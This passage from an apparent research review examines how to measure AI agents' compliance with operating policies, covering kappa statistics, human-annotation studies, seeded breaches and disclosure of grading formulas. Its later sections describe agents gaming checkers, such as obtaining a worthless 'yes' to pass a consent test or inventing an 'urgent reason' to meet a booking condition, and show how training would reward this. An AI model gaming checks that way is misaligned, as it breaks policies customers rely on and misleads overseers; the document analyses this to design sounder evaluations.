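In the sample, the checker missed only 2 of 82 breaches, or 2.4%. That figure is too low because the annotators read two-thirds of the flagged logs but only one in 49 of the others. Across all 10,000 conversations, the checker missed an estimated 99 of 219 breaches, a missed-violation rate of 45%. Its false-alarm rate, the share of compliant logs that it flagged, is 0.3%. A study should report the two rates separately because the overall accuracy of 98.7% does not show how much they differ.

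Even the 45% is a rough estimate, because two breaches in 200 logs are consistent with a true share from about 0.1% to 3.6%, which puts the missed-violation rate between 9% and 75%. Reading more logs is most useful where missed breaches are likely, such as in passed logs that contain a refund or that a language-model judge flagged. Each group then needs its own sample and weight.

### Agreement beyond chance

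When breaches are rare, two methods can agree on most logs simply because both pass nearly everything. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is how often the two would agree if each kept its own rate of positive verdicts but assigned them at random. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

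Elkoussy and Perez calculated it for their grounding predicate, which tests whether every name, path and number in an answer appeared in some tool output. They compared the predicate with a language-model judge on 1,917 trajectories. The two agreed on 77.6% of them. The predicate marked 20.9% of answers as grounded, and the judge marked 6.4%. The calculation goes like this:

1. By chance, both would mark an answer as grounded in 0.209 × 0.064 = 1.3% of cases.
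2. By chance, both would mark it as ungrounded in 0.791 × 0.936 = 74.0% of cases.
3. Chance agreement is the sum of the two, about 75.4% before rounding.
4. Kappa is (0.776 − 0.754) ÷ (1 − 0.754) = 0.09.

The observed agreement is therefore barely above chance. A program that marked every answer as ungrounded would match the judge's labels 93.6% of the time and have a kappa of 0.

The three percentages also determine how often each pair of verdicts occurred. Scaled to 2,000 trajectories, the counts are:

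| | Judge: grounded | Judge: ungrounded |
|---|---|---|
| Predicate: grounded | 49 | 369 |
| Predicate: ungrounded | 79 | 1,503 |

Elkoussy and Perez attribute the low kappa to class imbalance and conclude that the judge treats the predicate as a necessary but not sufficient condition for a grounded answer. But the predicate failed for 79 of the 128 answers the judge marked as grounded, which could not happen if the judge treated it as necessary. Class imbalance explains only part of the low kappa, which could have reached 0.41 with the same rates of positive verdicts. The comparison also can't show which method was right more often, because no person read the trajectories.

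Kappa's own drawback is that it depends on how common breaches are. Take a checker that misses 10% of breaches and flags 10% of compliant logs. If half the logs in a sample are breaches, its kappa against perfect annotators is 0.80. If only 2% are breaches, the same checker's kappa is 0.24. A kappa measured on a sample with added breaches therefore doesn't apply to ordinary logs.

### What studies with human readers found

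PROBE, the study of a simulated flight-booking agent, provides the clearest example of an automatic method failing. Mishra and colleagues used a language-model judge for four of the agent's policies, such as the one requiring confirmation before a change. Two of the paper's authors then labelled 208 instances from 85 conversations and disagreed on only one. On the other 207, the judge agreed with them 39.6% of the time, with a kappa of 0.08.

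| | People: breach | People: no breach |
|---|---|---|
| Judge: breach | 38 | 121 |
| Judge: no breach | 4 | 44 |

The judge missed 10% of the breaches and raised false alarms on 73% of the compliant instances. It would have matched the annotators twice as often if it had never reported a breach. None of its reports about the confirmation rule was right. Yet when Mishra and colleagues ran the judge repeatedly on the same questions, over 90% of its labels agreed with each other, so its consistency was weak evidence of its accuracy.

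They then scored all 20 policies again with deterministic checks. The best model they had trained to provoke violations exposed breaches of 60% of the policies under the original scoring and 55% under the new scoring. The ranking of methods didn't change. This shows that their main results don't depend on the faulty judge, but it doesn't validate the deterministic checks, because they used the human labels only to test the judge. Comparing the new checks with the same 207 labels would have taken almost no extra work.

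Hard-coded checks agreed with human annotators more often than a model judge did in *OpenComputer* (Wei, Ma and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 1,000 tasks in 33 desktop applications. Annotators judged 120 completed runs. The checks matched their verdicts on 113 runs and the model judge matched them on 95, although both used the same checklists. Much of the gap probably arose because the judge relied on screenshots and the agent's record of its reasoning and actions, while the checks read the application's stored data. For example, two words typed into one spreadsheet cell can look almost the same in a screenshot as two words typed into separate cells.

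These checks examine only the end state, so the result may not carry over to checks on procedure. Wei and colleagues also excluded 17 tasks that had a requirement code couldn't reliably verify, and human and program verdicts might well have differed more on those. Agreement was about 85% before repairs to the checks and became high only after them.

*Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* (Oota, Herrera and colleagues, September 2026) comes closer to judging procedure. In this study, agents wrote a plan and then acted on it, and a rule-based program tested whether they carried out the steps in order. Two annotators judged 100 of the trajectories from ALFWorld, a simulated household. They agreed on 71%, with a kappa of 0.35. The program's kappa was 0.31 with one annotator and 0.34 with the other.

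Judging compliance can be ambiguous. In one published example, the plan is to put one pillow on the sofa and then fetch a second. The agent tries to pick up the second pillow while still holding the first, and later picks it up at the right point. The program ignores extra actions, but a person could reasonably count the early attempt as a departure from the plan.

Oota and colleagues interpret the similar kappas as evidence that the program has no systematic bias, but a simple model suggests that the program is about as unreliable as one annotator. Suppose every trajectory has a right answer, half of them follow the plan, and the annotators make independent mistakes at the same rate. A kappa of 0.35 between the annotators then means that each is wrong about 20% of the time. A perfect program would have a kappa of 0.59 with each annotator, and one with a kappa of about 0.33 would be wrong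 about 23% of the time. If many of the trajectories have no right answer, we can infer little about the program from the kappas. In either case, the test used plans that the agents wrote for themselves, which are usually much shorter and simpler than a company's operating policy.

The expert review of SWE-CC covers real policies, but its reviewers judged checkers, not trajectories. Dang and colleagues gave two experienced software engineers the text of each rule, its context and written guidelines, and asked them to accept or reject its checker. The engineers independently reviewed 150 of the 823 checkers and agreed on 94.0% of them, with a kappa of 0.72. Kappa is much lower than the raw agreement because it corrects for chance, and two reviewers who each accept about 87% of checkers would agree on about 78% by chance.

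This kind of review can find a checker that misreads its rule, but the reviewer has to imagine the trajectories on which the code would fail. The acceptance rate also weights every checker equally, although some apply far more often than others. Rules on AI-assisted contributions applied in over 90% of runs, while rules on specialised changes applied in about 1%. One faulty checker in the first group could therefore produce more wrong verdicts than dozens in the second.

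### Finding out why verdicts differ

A disagreement may come from a faulty checker, a vague rule or a careless annotator. The organiser can usually find out which through adjudication. They return the log to each annotator with the steps the others cited, but without revealing who gave which verdict. Anyone who still disagrees has to explain how they read the rule, and the policy's owner then chooses between the readings. The table shows how this might work at the returns desk, with the faulty draft of R4 and an R2 formula that limits total refunds.

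| Log | Annotators | Checker | What adjudication finds | Cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B, identity check comes last | one pass, one breach | breach | one annotator overlooked the order and changes the answer | careless reading |
| J, customer says "Sure, whatever" | one pass, one breach | pass | both keep their answers and read "explicit" differently | vague rule |
| N, supervisor refuses approval | both breach | pass | both point to the refusal | faulty checker |
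| F, order 17 refunded twice | both pass | breach | both overlooked the second refund | careless reading |

Log F is a warning against treating the majority as right, because annotators who tire of a long log can miss the same step.

If one annotator disagrees with the others on every rule across many logs, that suggests carelessness, whereas disagreement among all the annotators on a single rule suggests that the rule is vague. If the annotators agree with each other but the checker keeps differing from them, the encoding or the labeler is probably wrong. The organiser can also include a few logs twice to see whether annotators contradict themselves.

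Wei and colleagues used a similar procedure to debug their checks, with a language model in place of the annotators. The checks and the model disagreed on 159 of 450 easy tasks. Wei and colleagues traced 76 of these disagreements to errors in the checks, and an automated process repaired 68. The checks' agreement with the human verdicts on the separate set of 120 runs then rose to 94%. So a language model that makes mistakes can still be useful for finding logs to recheck, provided that something other than its own verdict is used to settle the disagreements.

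The study should calculate kappa from the answers people gave before adjudication, because agreement after a discussion is almost always high. Logs whose verdict depends on a vague rule should be counted separately until the rule's owner has chosen an interpretation. Counting them as checker errors would blame the encoder for a gap in the policy. Careful readers disagree about such gaps, as did the people who separately encoded the Copyright Act.

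### Tests that need fewer annotators

Seeding avoids the shortage of real breaches. Someone takes a log that complies and changes one detail so that it breaks a known rule. Other changes should be harmless, to test for false alarms. Here are five edits to log A, with the verdicts of the four-transition machine and of the formulas for R1 to R3 that track only the order of events:

| Edit to log A | Correct verdict | Machine | Formulas |
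|---|---|---|---|
| Remove the identity check | breach of R1 | breach | breach |
| Refund order 18 instead of order 17 | breach of R2 | pass | pass |
| Change the customer's reply to "No, not yet" | breach of R3 | breach | breach |
| Repeat the order lookup | pass | breach | pass |
| Move the consent before the lookup | pass | breach | pass |

Five edits are enough to expose the missing order number in both encodings and the machine's false alarms on harmless changes. Only one person has to confirm that each edit does what it should. That person should work from the policy text and not be the encoder, who would tend to introduce only breaches the formula already covers. Each edit must also leave the log coherent. If someone removes an order lookup but keeps a message quoting the price, a model labeler may react to that inconsistency.

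Seeded breaches show which kinds of error a checker can detect, but not how often it errs in practice, because agents may break rules in ways that nobody thought to seed. Mishra and colleagues partly address this by training models to play customers who provoke an agent into real violations. Fixed scripts exposed breaches of one policy out of 20, compared with 11 for the best trained model. The 11 include only policies whose breaches the deterministic checks could detect, so people would have to read the conversations that passed to find missed violations. Also, over 90% of the agent's tool calls were searches, so breaches that occur during a booking or cancellation rarely came up, and seeding remains the easier way to test those rules.

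For vague terms, a few experts can rank borderline cases instead of labelling hundreds of logs. Suppose two managers rank five offers that an agent might make under R5 when it refuses a refund for a broken kettle: a free repair, an exchange, a 50% voucher, a 20% voucher and a $1 voucher. If they agree on the order but disagree about whether the 20% voucher is good enough, they share an idea of what is reasonable, and the owner only has to set the cut-off. A cut-off won't help if they rank the offers differently.

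A ranking can also test the labeler without a fixed cutoff for compliance. A labeler that accepts the 20% voucher and rejects the exchange is wrong wherever the managers set the cutoff. Ranking works less well when offers differ in several ways, such as value, delay and inconvenience, because there may be no single correct order.

### The missing comparison

None of these studies tests an encoding of a full operating policy against the judgments of people who read the policy and assess whole trajectories. The stroke-care study by Anani and colleagues has the right design, but it used only 49 mock patient records. An equivalent study for agents would need a policy that a company actually uses, an encoding that covers as much of it as possible, and annotators who had no part in writing either. It would report false alarms and missed violations for each rule, and identify the rules on which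 the annotators disagreed.

The amount of annotation required is an obstacle. Estimating the missed-violation rate of one rule to within ten percentage points can take about 100 breaches of that rule. Kang and colleagues counted 43 requirements in τ²-bench's airline policy, so testing all of them would take up to 4,300 breaches, and two people would have to read each log. It would take less work to seed breaches of every rule and have annotators read only real logs that the checker passed, where errors are hardest to find any other way.

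## Showing agents the encoding used to grade them

The studies that compared checkers with human readers mostly used logs from agents that had never seen the checker. An agent that has seen it may behave differently, so the measured agreement may not hold for its logs. "Seeing the encoding" can also mean several things, and a score measures something different in each case.

| What the agent gets | At the returns desk | What a high score shows |
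|---|---|---|
| Prose only | R1 to R5 as written | the agent read the policy as the encoder did, and followed it |
| A flowchart or pseudocode | a chart leading from *verify* to *refund* | the agent can carry out steps that someone else worked out from the policy |
| The exact formulas | `¬refund W agree` and the definition of *agree* | the agent can satisfy the checker |
| Verdicts during the task | "Blocked: no consent recorded" | the agent and the checker together produce logs that pass |
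| The score as a training reward | more reward for logs that pass | training produced behaviour that passes |

These conditions can be combined. For example, an agent that receives warnings has usually also read the prose procedure. An agent trained on the score may never see a formula.

### The arguments, tried on R3

The main argument for disclosure is fair notice. An agent that reads an unclear rule differently from the encoder fails without having broken any rule it was given. For example, *LEANGUARD* (2026) encodes the three policies of τ²-bench as 45 rules in Lean, and two of them are stricter than the policy text even though people reviewed each rule. The paper counts the calls stopped by those two rules separately, which is good practice, but an agent that had read only the policy could not have known about the stricter requirements. Disclosure might also make agents comply more often.

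There are two arguments against showing agents the formulas used to grade them. The test no longer measures whether the agent can read a policy, and an agent that knows a formula can satisfy it without fulfilling the rule's purpose.

R3 requires the customer's explicit consent before a refund. Suppose the encoder writes `¬refund W agree` and uses a crude test that makes *agree* true whenever the customer's message contains the word "yes". In each of these logs, the agent has already verified the customer and opened order 17, and it issues an $80 refund after the customer replies.

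| Log | Agent's message | Reply | R3 | Checker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| O | "I can refund $80 on order 17. Shall I?" | "Sure, go ahead." | followed | breach |
| P | "I can refund $80 on order 17. Please reply yes to confirm." | "Yes." | followed | pass |
| Q | "Please reply yes to continue." | "Yes." | broken | pass |

An agent that has read only the prose may well produce log O and lose marks because the log lacks a word that the policy doesn't require. An agent that has seen the definition of *agree* will produce P or Q. Disclosure removes this false alarm but gives agents more incentive to commit a violation that the encoding misses. Q may even look better to the store, because customers who would have turned down the refund also reply "yes".

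The definition causes the problem. If the labeler has to return the order and the amount that the customer agreed to, O and P pass and Q fails. An agent that sees this definition learns to name the order and the amount, which is what the store wanted. Showing agents a formula does less harm the better it fits its rule. Some gap usually remains. For example, an agent could still write "I can't help you further unless you accept $80 for order 17". For sensitive actions in another set of tests, *LEANGUARD* requires a fresh confirmation that can be used only once. That would stop an agent from reusing an old "yes", but not from pressuring the customer for a new one.

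An agent that produces a log like Q may have acted on a worthless "yes" because it misunderstood the customer, not because it was gaming the checker. *SOP-Maze* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2025) contains 397 tasks built from business procedures and conversations at the Chinese company Meituan. When a customer answered a sales pitch with "Haha, yeah, right. Sounds amazing", models took the sarcasm for interest. Three of the best models of the time levelled off at about 70% accuracy on this kind of task, even after the researchers removed the rest of the procedure.

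Fair notice requires telling the agent which readings of the policy its owner has approved, but not showing it the formulas. The readings can be stated in ordinary sentences, such as "The limit applies to all refunds on an order together" or "Consent must cover the order and the amount." The agent then knows everything the owner decided, but not which words the labeler looks for. Stating definitions this way also helps test the encoding, because a definition that would sound absurd as an instruction to staff, such as "the customer must use the word *yes*," probably shouldn't be in the checker.

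How much the other objection matters depends on why the store is testing. A benchmark meant to measure whether agents can follow a written policy should give them that policy, but a store that only wants its refunds handled properly has no reason to make the agent work out the procedure for itself.

### Prose, pseudocode and flowcharts

Xiao, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *FlowBench*, made the first broad comparison of formats. They wrote procedures for 51 scenarios, such as apartment searches and bill inquiries, as plain text. GPT-4 converted each one into Python-style pseudocode and into a flowchart in Mermaid, a text notation for diagrams, and people checked that the content had stayed the same. The models held whole conversations with a simulated user. These are the shares of conversations in which they met all of the user's goals, when they knew in advance which scenario applied:

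| Model | No procedure | Text | Pseudocode | Flowchart |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 35.1% | 41.7% | 43.2% | 42.7% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 31.9% | 41.5% | 37.8% | 40.6% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 29.8% | 37.0% | 31.3% | 34.9% |

Giving the models the procedure as text raised their success rates by 7 to 10 points. Replacing the text with a flowchart changed the rates by about two points at most, and slightly lowered them for two of the three models. Flowcharts did clearly better on a narrower test, in which the model saw a correct conversation so far and had to choose the next tool call. On that test, GPT-4o's F1 score was 75.5 with a flowchart and 69.1 with text. Xiao and colleagues conclude that flowcharts offer the best trade-off, partly because people can edit them easily. The models are long obsolete. The success rates also don't measure compliance with the procedure, because they come from GPT-4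 Turbo's judgment of whether the user's goals were met.

Later comparisons often change the content along with the format. τ²-bench (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025) has two versions of its telecom policy, and the second spells out the workflow for each type of problem in more detail. In ordinary runs, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini did slightly better with the second version. When they were also given the correct sequence of tool calls, both did worse with the second version than with the first, perhaps because it confused them. The gain in ordinary runs could come from the added detail as easily as from the format.

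*SOP-Agent* (Ye, Ma and colleagues, 2025) goes further and shows the agent only the part of the procedure it has reached. A program tracks the agent's place in a decision graph, describes the branches open to it and hides the tools that belong to other branches. GPT-4 completed 88.8% of 134 household tasks in ALFWorld with this help and 84.3% without it, a difference of six tasks. The graph contained the researchers' best strategies for the tasks, so the agent using it also had more information. It still sometimes ignored the graph. When told to pick up an object and examine it under a desk lamp, it tended to pick up the lamp. The paper also reports 99.8% accuracy on a customer-service benchmark that the researchers designed themselves.

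*PolicyGuide* offers the most informative recent comparison because it separates giving an agent a graph of the policy from guiding the agent through it. GPT-5.4 turned each τ²-bench policy into a graph. In one condition, the agent, also GPT-5.4, had the graph in its prompt. In two others, a second copy of the model, the verifier, followed the conversation and told the agent at each turn what it still had to do. The verifier used the prose policy in one of these conditions and the graph in the other. The figures are the shares of tasks that succeeded in all four runs.

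| Condition | Airline (50 tasks) | Retail (40) | Telecom (40) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 46% | 57.5% | 25% |
| Graph in the agent's prompt | 48% | 35% | 32.5% |
| Guidance from the prose policy | 52% | 57.5% | 35% |
| Guidance from the graph | 62% | 72.5% | 67.5% |

With the graph in its prompt, the agent failed nine of the 23 retail tasks it had completed without the graph. Errors in the graph probably don't explain this, since the verifier did well with the same graph. The type of policy may matter more. The researchers found that 54% of the telecom policy's requirements depend on a fixed order of steps, compared with under 4% of the retail policy's, so in retail the graph adds little and makes the prompt longer. Even in telecom, the agent completed only three more tasks with the graph in its prompt, compared with 17 more when it received guidance from the graph.

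Prose can also work better than a structured format. *PolicyGuard: Prompt-Configurable Semantic DLP for LLM Coding Agents* (2026), which is unrelated to the PolicyGuard of Kang and colleagues, describes a model that screens requests to coding agents for leaks of confidential data. The model was 6.1 percentage points more accurate with its policy in prose than in JSON, a data format built from labelled fields. The JSON version raised fewer false alarms, 1.3% against 3.0%, because it let more requests through. The researchers suggest that the model treats prose as instructions and JSON as data. They also say that phrases such as "even if the user frames the request as hypothetical" convey intent better than a JSON rule, so the two versions may not have had the same content. Screening single requests differs from following a procedure, so the result may not carry over to the returns desk.

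None of this suggests that a benchmark has to convert its policy into a chart to be fair to agents.

### Warnings and advice during the task

Elkoussy and Perez ran their seven models again with the checker switched on. In the block-and-warn setting, the checker stops an offending call and explains why, but lets the call through if the agent repeats it unchanged. In the soft-block setting, a third breach of the same constraint leads to escalation, and the checker ends the run. These are the average compliance scores:

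| Model | No intervention | Block and warn | Soft block |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-397B-A17B | 0.909 | 0.896 | 0.937 |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 0.874 | 0.829 | 0.799 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 0.831 | 0.891 | 0.724 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.789 | 0.961 | 0.877 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.735 | 0.823 | 0.739 |
| Gemma-4-26B-A4B | 0.617 | 0.717 | 0.623 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0.596 | 0.867 | 0.530 |

Warnings helped five of the seven models. The other two, which had complied best without warnings, did worse with them. Ending runs early was often harmful because the agent could no longer recover.

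The average compliance score rose by 0.09 with warnings, but the share of correct answers rose by only about two percentage points. Some of the gain in compliance may be automatic, since a blocked call that the agent doesn't repeat is never carried out. Each task's constraints come from its own correct run, so a warning about an argument or the order of calls also reveals part of the run the agent is supposed to reproduce.

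An agent can gradually infer a formula from its verdicts, even if nobody shows it the formula. At the returns desk, an agent blocked for lack of consent can reword its question until a refund goes through. If the checker accepts any "yes", the agent may discover this within a few attempts.

MENTOR's advice provides stronger evidence that feedback improves real compliance. Anand and colleagues measured how often an agent completed a task compliantly in all five runs.

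| Tasks | GPT-5.4 mini, alone | GPT-5.4 mini, with MENTOR | Claude Haiku 4.5, alone | Claude Haiku 4.5, with MENTOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purchasing and travel | 62% | 77% | 64% | 72% |
| Sneaky Sasquatch | 49% | 63% | 58% | 72% |
| Retail | 21% | 40% | 23% | 26% |
| Airline | 34% | 61% | 55% | 64% |

The standard errors are 5 to 8 points, so Haiku's three-point gain in retail could easily be chance, while GPT-5.4 mini's 19-point gain probably isn't. These results are more convincing than the AgentLTL ones because Claude Opus 5 wrote MENTOR's rules, while GPT-5.4 separately wrote the MANTRA checks used to score the runs. An agent that had only learned to satisfy MENTOR's rules would not automatically have passed MANTRA's checks. However, the same research group built both, and the two models may have been misled by the same phrase.

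The advice seems to matter more than the blocking. In retail, Gemma 4 scored 16% alone, 19% with rules in AgentSpec, which blocks calls without suggesting alternatives, and 40% with MENTOR. Anand and colleagues found that agents without advice often kept repeating a blocked call. The comparison doesn't fully isolate the effect of advice, because the AgentSpec version also used keywords instead of a model to recognise events.

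Alamdari and colleagues tested a reminder built from the formula. Their monitor simulates the agent's next three steps several times and, if a breach looks likely, adds the unmet part of the formula to the prompt in plain language. At the returns desk, the unmet part of R5 after a refusal is `◇explain`, so the reminder would be something like "You still have to explain why you refused." They also tested two other interventions. One samples five possible actions and chooses the one with the fewest predicted breaches. The other hands the next step to a copy of the model instructed only to obey the rules.

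In each of three simulated environments, every model broke fewer rules with at least one of the three interventions, and task performance didn't drop significantly. A different intervention may have produced the improvement in some cases, so this result doesn't show that the reminder worked everywhere. Where the reminder did help, it did so by pointing out which rule mattered at that moment, not by disclosing a new one, since the agents already had the full list of rules at every step.

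### Training on the score

Elkoussy and Perez also used their compliance score to train Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model, on 300 short examples. The score made up half of the reward. A quarter depended on the final answer and a quarter on how closely the model's calls matched the correct run. They left two kinds of procedure out of training to test whether the model would learn more than the patterns in those examples.

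| Test | Compliance before | Compliance after | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two unseen kinds of procedure (39 tasks) | 0.628 | 0.803 | 7.7% | 46.2% |
| Familiar procedures, new tool names (39) | 0.647 | 0.772 | 23.1% | 61.5% |
| Full benchmark (360) | 0.562 | 0.775 | 13.4% | 57.2% |

On the full benchmark, the average number of tool calls fell from about 50 to 9, so the trained model had largely stopped making aimless calls. It still failed every task with nested loops and branches. The gains on unseen procedures are good evidence that the model learned something general about carrying out instructions in order. It is unclear how much the compliance score contributed, because the experiment didn't include a second model trained only on the other half of the reward.

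The experiment also couldn't have revealed the main danger, which is that training exploits a gap between the formula and the rule. Its constraints come from the program that defines the task, so there is almost no such gap. There is one for R3. Suppose half of an agent's reward is for compliance and half for completed refunds, and the checker accepts any "yes". If the agent asks properly, as in log P, 80% of customers agree. It complies with the other 20% too, by issuing no refund, so its average reward is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.90. If it asks as in log Q, 98% say "yes" and the average reward is 0.99. Training would therefore favour asking as in log Q, even though this breaks R3 with 98% of customers.

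Two findings come close to showing this behaviour in real agents. One is the vacuous refusals in the grounding experiment, though those models had received a stricter prompt and had not been trained on the score. The other comes from Anand and colleagues, whose agents worked from the travel manual alone and often tried to book business class after making up the "urgent reason" it requires. When an agent supplies the evidence itself, it can evidently meet the letter of a condition without seeing a formula. MENTOR prevents this by taking the urgency from the employee's original request.

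### Disclosed rules and held-out checks

A store can get most of the benefits of disclosure without revealing the test to the agent. It would give the agent the policy with the approved readings written into it, and use the main encoding for warnings and optionally for training. Someone who hasn't seen that encoding would write a second set of checks from the same policy and readings. These held-out checks would never appear in a prompt, a warning or a reward. They must test only rules the agent has been given, or the agent would again be unfairly graded on readings it hasn't seen.

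For R3, the main encoding might look for a customer's agreement before each refund. The held-out set could include:

- a check that the agent's message named the order and the amount before the customer replied;
- a check that the customer's later messages don't express surprise at the refund;
- simulated customers who want a replacement, turn down a refund when offered one, and reply "yes" to anything vague.

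The simulated customers are the best of these because an agent that collects a bare "yes" will refund people who never wanted a refund, and a person can see that mistake without interpreting anything.

To measure the effect of disclosure, the store should keep the tasks and both sets of checks fixed and change only what the agent sees. *Do Coding Agents Follow AGENTS.md?* (2026) uses this kind of design to study wording. It adds one rule to a software project's instruction file, worded as a direct order, an order with a reason, a conditional or a prohibition. Each version requires the comment `# @tracked` under every Python function that the agent adds or changes. No agent would write that comment out of habit, so its presence is good evidence that the agent read the rule.

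Suppose showing an agent the formulas raises its score on the main encoding from 80% to 95%. If its held-out score rises about as much, the agent has become more compliant. If the held-out score doesn't change, the agent has probably learned to satisfy the checker without following the procedure more closely. People should then read the logs that pass the main encoding but fail a held-out check, since these will include both real evasions and mistakes in the checks.

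*PolicyGuide* has already done something similar. Two of its researchers each used the telecom policy and support manual to list the steps a proper run must contain and their required order, then reconciled their lists. Guidance from the graph raised the share of runs that both solved the problem and met every listed condition from 17.5% to 56.2%, so the guidance improved more than the benchmark's own score. But 37% of the guided runs that solved the problem still broke at least one condition.

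Under this design, it is hard to keep a held-out check both independent and fair. A check that closely resembles the main encoding will miss the same evasions, while one that differs a lot is more likely to contain a reading that nobody approved, and the agent loses marks for something it was never told. Held-out checks also become less useful over time, because a developer who disputes a verdict is entitled to see the check behind it, and one who sees only the scores can still adjust the agent until they improve. The store would have to keep writing new checks, each of which needs testing against human judgment before its verdicts count.
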